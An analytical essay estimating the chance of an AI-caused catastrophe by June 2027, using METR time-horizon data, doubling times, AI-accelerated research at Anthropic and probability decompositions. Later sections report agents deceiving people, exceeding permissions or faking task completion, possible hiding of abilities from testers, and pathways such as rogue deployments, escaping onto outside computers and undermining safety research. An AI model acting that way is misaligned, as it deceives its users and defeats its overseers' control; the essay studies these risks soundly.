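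Jurkovic also thinks developers would more likely than not notice what was happening. They would see one year's worth of progress before they saw five, and a tenfold increase in time horizon before a thousandfold one. If the increase came through automated research, they would certainly know that they had automated it. They might miss it if capabilities jumped a long way between two rounds of testing, or if the system was capable enough to hide its abilities from the people testing it. METR thought it would be relatively easy for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise METR's tests as tests, though it found no sign of deliberate underperformance in the 81 transcripts it examined. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not independently verify. Noticing would prevent a catastrophe only if the developer then stopped or contained the system.

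Finally, Jurkovic raises the estimate from under 2% to about 3% for unknown unknowns. It is easy to misread this as a 3% chance of catastrophe, but it is the chance that some system *becomes able* to cause one. If $R$ means that a system reaches the threshold and $C$ means that a catastrophe happens, then

$$P(C) = P(R)\,P(C \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(C \mid \text{not } R)$$

If the threshold is right, no catastrophe can happen below it, so the second term is zero and $P(C)$ can't exceed 3%. The actual probability could be lower, because a system that reaches the threshold may never attempt anything harmful, or may try and fail. The 3% is 600 times the illustrative starting number of 0.005%, but the two don't conflict, because the 3% is an upper limit and they cover different time windows.

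If the threshold is wrong, the second term matters, and its weight, $P(\text{not } R)$, is about 97%. For illustration, if systems below the threshold had a one in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe in six months, this term would add almost half a percentage point to the total probability. The dispute over the argument is mostly about whether this term can be ignored.

### Total labour or the longest indivisible task

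A commenter on Jurkovic's post objected that total labour is the wrong thing to measure. AI systems can already write a billion words of fiction, which would take a person far longer than a year. They manage it because the job breaks into short pieces, so a system that can write one story can write a million of them. What limits a system, on this view, is the longest piece of the work that it can't break up. If a project consists of pieces that take people $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots, \ell_k$ hours, the total labour is

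$$L = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_k$$

and the longest piece is

$$M = \max(\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots, \ell_k)$$

Jurkovic sets the threshold using $L$, and the commenter would use $M$, which can be much smaller.

The commenter agreed that a catastrophe would take more than a year of human labour, but doubted that any single part of it would take a year, or even that there are year-long tasks that can't be divided. This seems a valid criticism of the inference. A bricklayer can spend a year building a wall without needing the ability to do any single task that takes a year.

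Jurkovic's caution about the size of the project partly answers this objection. If a catastrophe takes a century of labour, or 200,000 hours, a 2,000-hour threshold rests only on the assumption that one indivisible piece makes up at least 1% of the work. That is a much weaker assumption than treating the whole project as one task, but Jurkovic gives no example of such a piece.

Splitting a project also creates a problem, because the pieces have to work together. Suppose a plan takes a work-year, or about 250 eight-hour days, and every day's work must succeed. If each day's work independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 8% of the time. At 99.9% per day, it succeeds 78% of the time. Systems in 2025 were far less reliable than this. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete tasks 80% of the time only if they took people about 30 minutes, less than a fifth of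 its ordinary time horizon. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* similarly argues that demanding higher reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold, and that real work consists of tasks that are hard to separate.

This reply is weaker if the system can tell when a piece has failed and try again. A program that crashes can be fixed and rerun, so even a system that succeeds half the time gets through 250 such pieces in about 500 attempts. The system can't recover this way from a mistake that alerts the police or only shows up months later. Splitting therefore helps more when more of the project gives quick, private feedback. Writing software usually gives such feedback, but deceiving people and holding on to stolen resources often don't.

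Running many copies of a system strengthens the objection. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* suggests comparing an AI system with a group of $n$ people working together for a time $t$, rather than with one person. Two thousand copies could do 2,000 hours of human work at once if each took a one-hour piece. A time horizon does not count this output, because it measures success on tasks that one person does from start to finish. But copies don't help with steps that must be done in sequence, and someone or something must still divide the work and combine the results. Parallel copies therefore make $L$ an even worse measure but do little to reduce $M$.

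### How low could the threshold be?

The same commenter thought that task length would limit systems with *reliable* one-month horizons no more than it limits people, and that this might be true even at one week, though that was unlikely. People also carry out long projects by doing shorter tasks, keeping notes and checking their progress. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* similarly observes that most jobs need little planning or execution beyond a month. It adds that METR's tasks are technical, so success on them may not carry over to other work.

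Another commenter asked whether this meant horizons as METR measures them or the "True Time Horizon", and the objector said it was closer to the "True Time Horizon". So a one-month score on METR's tests would not necessarily be enough, although the objector thought the claim fairly plausible for well-defined AI research work too.

Someone who accepts the objection can still use Jurkovic's method, but with different inputs. The table shows how long a system with a two-hour horizon would take to reach lower thresholds, counting a month as 167 working hours.

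| Threshold | Factor above two hours | Doublings | Time at six months per doubling | Time at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 1,000 | 10 | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 84 | 6.4 | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Work-week (40 hours) | 20 | 4.3 | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Work-day (8 hours) | 4 | 2 | 1 year | 8 months |

The argument still held in 2025 if the threshold was one month. To reach it, a system would have needed half a year's ordinary progress plus about three transformer-sized jumps, each worth a year of progress. The argument was weak for a one-day threshold, because a single such jump would have been more than enough if it took effect at once. If such jumps come once a decade, the chance of at least one in any six months is about 5%.

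The commenter gave a massive, coordinated cyberattack on critical infrastructure worldwide as an example of a catastrophe that involves no long indivisible task. In 2025, the commenter thought the main obstacles to an AI system doing this on its own were insufficient programming skill, difficulty following a passable plan without blundering, lack of access to enough unmonitored computing power, and alignment, meaning that the system would not want to do it. Only following a plan seemed to depend much on time horizon. The commenter would not have been very surprised if a system that could carry out the attack were still unreliable at one-day AI research tasks.

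METR's evidence gives some reason to think that a threshold of one day is too low. METR projected a horizon of 20 hours, more than double that, and still thought rogue replication very unlikely, because evading the police and fraud investigators would require much more reliable work than passing a benchmark. It noted that AI agents that could solve hour-long coding problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR was judging how test results translate to the real world, and it has not measured a threshold for either precursor. But its judgement counts against assuming that an AI with a one-day horizon on software tasks could carry out sabotage that takes a day.

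The cyberattack example also weakens the argument more than the conclusion. Two of the four obstacles, computing power and alignment, would remain even if every AI system had a one-year time horizon. The commenter considered the scenario very unlikely in the near term and put the chance of a large-scale AI catastrophe within six months below 5%, without relying on time horizons. Someone can therefore reject Jurkovic's threshold and still think the near-term risk is low, but they need separate evidence about the other obstacles.

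### Whether time horizon can supply a threshold at all

Some doubts would remain even if everyone agreed on the number of hours. The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an arbitrary cutoff. Fitting the curve given earlier to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% and 80% horizons and extending it to 2,000-hour tasks gives a success rate of about 0.4%. That extrapolation is unreliable because METR had very few tasks longer than 20 hours, but it illustrates that a horizon far below the threshold does not by itself make success impossible, particularly if many copies try. The best reply is that an early failed attempt at a catastrophe, unlike a failed attempt at a test, would probably alert people and make later attempts harder.

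The measurements are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimates a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about two doublings above the central estimate, or one year of progress at Jurkovic's pace. An error of that size barely affects an argument with a margin of ten doublings, but it could eliminate the margin if the threshold is one day.

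A more serious problem is that, according to METR, time horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. A system with a two-hour horizon on software tasks might have a 200-hour horizon for breaking into computer networks, so the software score would greatly understate its hacking ability. It could equally be far worse at persuading people or running a physical operation, which would make the argument too pessimistic. A catastrophe probably requires several kinds of skill, and the system would be limited by the weakest one it needs. An average over software tasks does not show which skill that is.

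Jurkovic acknowledges that mapping time horizons to dangerous abilities may be fundamentally flawed, and that horizons may grow faster than exponentially. For example, mastering one-week tasks might suddenly make an AI capable of one-year tasks. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's time-horizon paper, writes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that there is a good argument for eventual faster growth. He reasons that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But there is little data on how sharply growth will accelerate. In a timelines model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing this parameter can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

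Gradual acceleration would not have been enough to defeat Jurkovic's argument within six months. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fixed fraction $r$ of the time before it. Ten doublings then take

$$4 \times \frac{1 - r^{10}}{1 - r} \text{ months}$$

With $r = 0.9$, ten doublings take 26 months. For them to take only six months, $r$ has to be about one third. The second doubling then takes around six weeks, the third two weeks, and the fourth less than five days, which is effectively a sudden jump.

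Such a jump is conceivable if long tasks need only a few extra skills. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* discusses the view that a general skill such as long-term planning could arrive soon and quickly enable AI to do long tasks. People seem to have something like this skill already. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* observes that human intelligence does not seem to depend much on task length, since plenty of teenagers write fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play. The first paper also notes that people very rarely do months of software work without outside feedback, and often do it in teams. It is therefore unclear what a one-year time horizon would measure, and a system may need no further skill to go from month-long to year-long tasks.

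## The capability argument repeated with measurements from late 2026

Jurkovic's argument for 2025 had a margin of ten doublings, from a time horizon of about two hours to a threshold of 2,000 hours. Repeating it for the six months from December 2026 requires the current time horizon and doubling time, both of which METR measures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on its tasks. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who complete it, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR's reviewers check for runs in which it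 cheated. METR then fits its logistic curve to the results.

The 50% success rate at an agent's time horizon is an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if failures were random, because the system keeps failing some tasks however often it tries. This supports Jurkovic's side of the dispute over the threshold.

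METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which also supports the critics. A time horizon is therefore closer to the length of a project's longest indivisible piece than to its total labour.

The people whom METR times also start each task without background knowledge. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, so a 40-hour horizon corresponds to less than a week's work by someone who already knows the project.

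### From two hours to a work week

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The first three rows of the table below come from those estimates. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's page in the spring.

| Model | METR's first estimate | 50% time horizon | Interval |
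|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March. When it published the result, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used.

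The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It added more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, the main results are that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a work week, and that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

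A doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days, is fast compared with the whole record but not with the last few years. In January, METR estimated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Trends that start with GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, may be misleading because they include a range where growth was unusually easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Between two and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for AI systems. Above 30 minutes, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. The recent pace does not seem to depend on the easy range, though. From o3 in April 2025 to the early Mythos Preview in March 2026, the horizon went from two hours to at least 16, which is three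 doublings in eleven months, or one every 3.7 months.

The increase from 16 hours in March to 40 hours in November looks slower, at 1.3 doublings in eight months, or one every six months. This comparison is weak because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and METR calls the March figure unreliable, but it is a reason not to treat the 3.6-month doubling time as exact.

### How the 2025 forecast turned out

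Jurkovic's six-month window ended without any publicly tested system coming near a work-year. The early Mythos Preview, at 16 hours, was seven doublings short. This is only slight evidence for Jurkovic's estimate of under 2%, since someone who had given a 30% chance would also have expected no system to reach the threshold.

Jurkovic's assumed growth rate of one doubling every six months is easier to test, and it was too low. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, the time horizon rose from GPT-5's level in August 2025 to 16 hours in March 2026. That is 2.2 doublings in seven months, nearly twice the assumed pace. The starting point was also too low, because the new tasks raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Part of the apparent loss of margin therefore comes from that revision rather than from growth.

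METR's central estimate for Mythos Preview also exceeded METR's own upper limit. Its projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 97.5th percentile of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, and the Mythos Preview estimate passed that in March. The projection was for OpenAI's models and Mythos Preview is Anthropic's, but anyone concerned with the most capable system from any developer would have been wrong to rely on that limit.

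In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, gave a median forecast that the best AI models would be able to complete 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), and by November the best models had reached about 40 hours. In April, Lee assumed a doubling time of six or seven months and expected week-long tasks in 2027.

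### The calculation for December 2026

Raising the horizon from 40 hours to 2,000 takes $\log_2 50 = 5.6$ doublings, or about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling. In about a year, the margin has shrunk from ten doublings to fewer than six. A one-month threshold of 167 hours is 2.1 doublings away, or about seven months.

On these central figures, no system would reach either threshold by June 2027, but a small error could change that for the one-month threshold. A simple way to allow for error is to give the doubling time $D$ a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of $D$ follows a bell curve. A median of 3.6 months and a log standard deviation of 0.5 give about a two-thirds chance that $D$ is between 2.2 and 5.9 months, a range that covers METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 and 2024. The spread is a judgment rather than a fit to the data.

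If a threshold is $n$ doublings away, a system reaches it within six months when $D$ is at most $6/n$. The probability is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(6/n) - \ln 3.6}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the one-year threshold, the doubling time has to be under 1.1 months, and the probability is about 0.7%. For the one-month threshold, 2.9 months is fast enough, and the probability is about 34%.

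Someone unsure which threshold is right can weight the two. With purely illustrative weights of 75% for one year and 25% for one month, the result is

$$0.75 \times 0.7\% + 0.25 \times 34\% \approx 9\%$$

This 9% is the first input to the running illustrative estimate. Like Jurkovic's 3%, it is the chance that some system becomes able to cause a catastrophe. The chance that a system actually causes one could be far lower.

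Almost all of the 9% comes from the one-month threshold, so the total depends as much on the weight given to that threshold as on METR's measurements. The weights also leave out lower thresholds. The best systems already have time horizons of a work week, so each percentage point of weight moved from one year to one week would add almost a full point to the total. The fact that these systems have not caused a catastrophe is only a weak reason to leave out the one-week threshold, because they have not existed for long and may be able to do things they have never attempted.

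The next table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | One-year threshold | One-month threshold | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above: 40 hours, median doubling time 3.6 months | 0.7% | 34% | 9% |
| Current horizon 20 hours | 0.3% | 11% | 3% |
| Current horizon 80 hours | 2% | 82% | 22% |
| Median doubling time 6 months | 0.03% | 7% | 2% |
| Median doubling time 1.8 months | 15% | 83% | 32% |

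Halving or doubling the current horizon, or halving the doubling time, therefore changes the answer by a factor of about two to four. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months would have a larger effect, cutting the 9% to about 0.9%. In 2025, errors of a factor of two would hardly have mattered because the thresholds were much further away.

### How far to trust the horizon

The current horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January set that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The hardest took about 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the data no longer limit how high its horizon could be, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved that model's estimate, which he remembered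 as 14 and a half hours, to eight or 20.

By June the problem was worse. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least 50 dollars an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost 8,000 dollars or more, and Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers free to spend weeks on it. The lengths of the longest tasks will therefore probably remain estimates.

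The doubling time seems more robust than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, slightly more than the factor of two in the table.

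The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and real growth would be faster than measured.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

METR can score most of its tasks automatically, and AI companies can use the same kind of scoring in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer. It cautions that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but had too few earlier results to be confident.

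METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR had seen Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task and sometimes misread subtle instructions.

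These weaknesses matter because deceiving officials or evading investigators would also take judgment. A system with a 40-hour horizon on programming tasks could therefore probably manage only shorter projects against people trying to stop it, though the difference would be smaller for a project that consists almost entirely of hacking.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. One extrapolation from benchmark scores gives the best systems a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

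The factor of 133 probably exaggerates the gap. In METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon at 80% success was less than a fifth of the horizon at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of a work week corresponds to an 80% horizon of less than eight hours, which is up to 40 times OpenAI's figure. Naam gets similar factors, 33 and 41, by comparing the same models in both kinds of data.

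Even a factor of 40 would restore most of the margin. From 12 minutes to 167 hours is 9.7 doublings, nearly as many as Jurkovic relied on in 2025, and for a lower threshold. But an 80% horizon on real work is hard to interpret, because if more than a fifth of the jobs staff give an AI are impossible or too vague to complete, no system, however capable, can reach 80% at any length. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. The internal figures are good evidence that the benchmark horizon overstates ability at messy work, but they don't show by how much.

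### Models that are not public

METR's public horizons also lag behind the best existing systems, and the question covers every AI system, including those that only a company's staff can use. The lag can be several weeks. For example, METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and its summary appeared on 9 November. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a seven-week lead would mean an internal horizon of about 54 hours when the public one is 40, and would raise the 9% to 14%.

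METR found Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. That judgment makes it less likely that full automation, which would raise the time horizon most abruptly, is already possible. Partial automation can still shorten the horizon's doubling time.

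### Faster progress at Anthropic

In 2025 Jurkovic saw automated AI research as the main way for progress to exceed the trend. On 5 November 2026 METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, where METR staff had worked from August to October, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR judges that Anthropic's models have probably been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration.

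The public evidence is mostly one index, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the factor is 1.4. METR says it may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

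Outsiders cannot check much of the rest. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may well be right, since METR's staff saw the evidence, but everyone else has to rely on their judgment.

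A graph with so few points can also be read another way. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the scores fit quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, then growth at 1.63 times the old rate. The distinction affects the forecast for the next six months, because a jump from a larger model does not recur every few months the way gains from a faster growth rate do.

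### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. If algorithms used to supply a fraction $a$ of progress and computing power grows as before, then overall progress doubles when algorithms improve $k$ times as fast, where

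$$ak + (1-a) = 2, \quad \text{so} \quad k = 1 + \frac{1}{a}$$

$k$ is 3 when $a$ is one half and 2.5 when $a$ is two thirds. These values match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so raising the rate by a factor of $k$ takes $k^2$ times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times. Each improvement also makes the next harder to find, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

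The staff reports are weak evidence. A METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that figure. Anthropic's researchers have better models and may use them more, so a higher figure is plausible, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. The factor of ten also depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and experiments. Cotra describes it as very uncertain.

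The extrapolation adds the possibility of compounding to the capability argument. Better models speed up the research that produces the next models, so the doubling time keeps falling. Cotra writes that if this continues unchecked, the naive result is superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

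Compounding growth is slowest at the start, so even on this path much of the gain could come after June 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time also comes from models up to November 2026, so it should already include some of the acceleration so far. Halving it to 1.8 months would mean assuming the pace doubles again. The lognormal distribution gives a doubling time that short about an 8% chance. Anyone who finds Cotra's argument persuasive may think that is too low. If they gave a further doubling of the pace a one-in-four chance, with the other inputs unchanged, the 9% would become about 15%.

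## From being capable to causing a catastrophe

The illustrative 9% is the chance that some AI system becomes able to cause a large-scale catastrophe by June 2027. For a catastrophe to happen, such a system must also attempt it and succeed in time. Let $R$ mean, as before, that a capable system exists within the window, $A$ that such a system pursues a catastrophic course without anyone telling it to, and $S$ that it succeeds before the window closes. If only capable systems can cause a catastrophe, then

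$$P(C) = P(R)\,P(A \mid R)\,P(S \mid A, R)$$

With illustrative inputs of 9% for capability, 5% for an attempt and 2% for success, this gives

$$0.09 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.00009$$

or 0.009%, which is about one in 11,000. This is the running estimate before any correction. It is less than twice the starting number of 0.005%, but the two do not confirm each other. Nobody has measured the 5% or the 2%, and other defensible guesses would easily move the product by a factor of ten.

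Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the 5% applies to systems able to carry out a catastrophe rather than to today's models. Such systems would probably be more capable than any that evaluators have studied so far. The 5% is the chance that at least one of them makes an attempt. If there were 1,000 independent systems, each with a one in 20,000 chance of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 5%. Copies of a single model are not independent, because they share their training and may all have the same flaw.

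The 2% chance of success is low partly because the system would have so little time. Almost all of the 9% comes from cases where a one-month time horizon is enough. Under the lognormal distribution used for the doubling time, in half of those cases the system reaches that horizon more than four and a half months into the window, leaving less than six weeks to kill 100 million people. The chance of success should be higher if permanent loss of control counts as the catastrophe. Raising it from 2% to 10%, for instance, would raise the estimate to 0.045%.

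### Multiplying uncertain guesses

Someone who gives a 5% chance of an attempt may also think 0.5% or 50% could be right. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry in the Future Fund's AI essay contest, examines what happens when probabilities this uncertain are multiplied. Bates adapted a model from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires six steps. In a survey, 42 people gave a probability for each step, assuming someone builds AGI. The average answers ranged from 57%, for AI systems gaining enough power to permanently disempower humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build such systems. Multiplying the six averages gives an 18.7% chance of a catastrophe.

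Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. The results are skewed towards low values because one low answer can pull down the whole product, and a high answer at another step can't make up for it, since no answer can exceed 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged.

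However, 1.6% is the wrong number for someone who wants a single probability of catastrophe. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 20% and an even chance that it is 0.2%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then the ordinary average, 10.1%, while the geometric mean is 2%. Someone who sold insurance priced at 2% would expect to lose a lot of money. And when the factors are independent, the ordinary average of their product is just the product of their averages:

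$$E[XYZ] = E[X]\,E[Y]\,E[Z]$$

Drawing the answers at random therefore can't bring the average much below 18.7%. Bates acknowledges that the simple mean stays much higher than the geometric mean, and puts more weight on the spread of results than on the 1.6%. That seems right, because the spread shows that most combinations of the survey answers imply a fairly low risk, and that a minority implying a very high risk account for much of the average.

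Bates also points out that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the factors are correlated. They probably are, since a respondent who expects AI to be hard to align may well expect it to be hard to contain too. The method draws each answer from a different person, which removes that correlation. The survey also reflects the views of people already interested in AI risk, and its model includes only one AGI, although containing one would not mean that people could contain the next. To test the objection that anyone could push the result down by adding uncertain steps, Bates merged the six steps into four, which left the geometric mean largely unchanged.

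Uncertainty can raise the running estimate. Suppose the 9% is fixed, but the 5% and the 2% are each equally likely to be ten times too high, exactly right or ten times too low.

| How the errors in the 5% and the 2% are related | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No errors | 0.009% |
| Independent | 0.12% |
| Always in the same direction | 0.30% |
| Always in opposite directions | 0.009% |

The estimate rises from 0.009% to 0.12% because guessing too low produces a larger absolute error than guessing too high. If the chance of an attempt is really 50%, the guess of 5% was 45 percentage points too low, but if it is really 0.5%, the guess was only 4.5 points too high. Multiplying typical or middle values for each factor therefore gives a product that is too low. Using values already averaged over the possibilities avoids this problem, as long as the factors are independent. The running estimate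 treats the 5% and the 2% as such averages, so it stays at 0.009%.

Averaging each factor separately does not account for correlation between them. With the same relative spread around averages of 5% and 2%, the estimate would rise to 0.022% if the errors always went in the same direction. There are good reasons to expect some correlation of this kind. A system that can hide its aims from its testers is more likely to reach the point of making an attempt and more likely to succeed. A system that can judge its own chances might make an attempt only when they are good. But a reckless system might try early and often, and fail because it is reckless.

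### Means, motive and opportunity

Evaluators have some evidence about whether AI systems would attempt harm and get away with it, though they rarely express it as probabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without any person's knowledge or approval.

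METR sorted the evidence into *means* (what harmful actions the agents could take), *motive* (whether they might try) and *opportunity* (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). These correspond roughly to capability, attempt and success in the product above, except that success also depends on means, because a system must be more capable to get past better safeguards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Monitoring systems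 in real use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

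This supports a low probability of success for the systems of early 2026, since a system that a company can shut down is unlikely to kill 100 million people. It is weaker evidence about the chance of an attempt. Deceiving a user to finish a coding task is very different from wanting to overpower humanity, and the lack of observed power-seeking is reassuring. But a system could also do enormous harm while recklessly pursuing an ordinary goal, and the 5% has to include that case.

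The finding is also nine months old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after its assessment and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The best measured time horizon has more than doubled since March. Any company could have left the exercise without the public finding out, and METR says its need for good working relationships affected some of its judgment calls, though it stands by its conclusions. Also, one reader could take "plausibly" to mean 10% and another could take it to mean 60%.

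### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a more formal argument and covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. In between, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models.

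The danger in question is that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions in a way that makes later disaster more likely. Anthropic considered eight pathways, such as undermining safety research, escaping onto outside computers and influencing decisions in a major government. The online post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the argument splits the risk from these pathways into three kinds of misalignment and then splits each kind into factors. In simplified notation,

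$$\text{risk} = \sum_i p_i\,h_i\,u_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, $h_i$ the expected harm if it does, and $u_i$ the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic rated most of the factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and present in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
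| Unknown and present only in some situations | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

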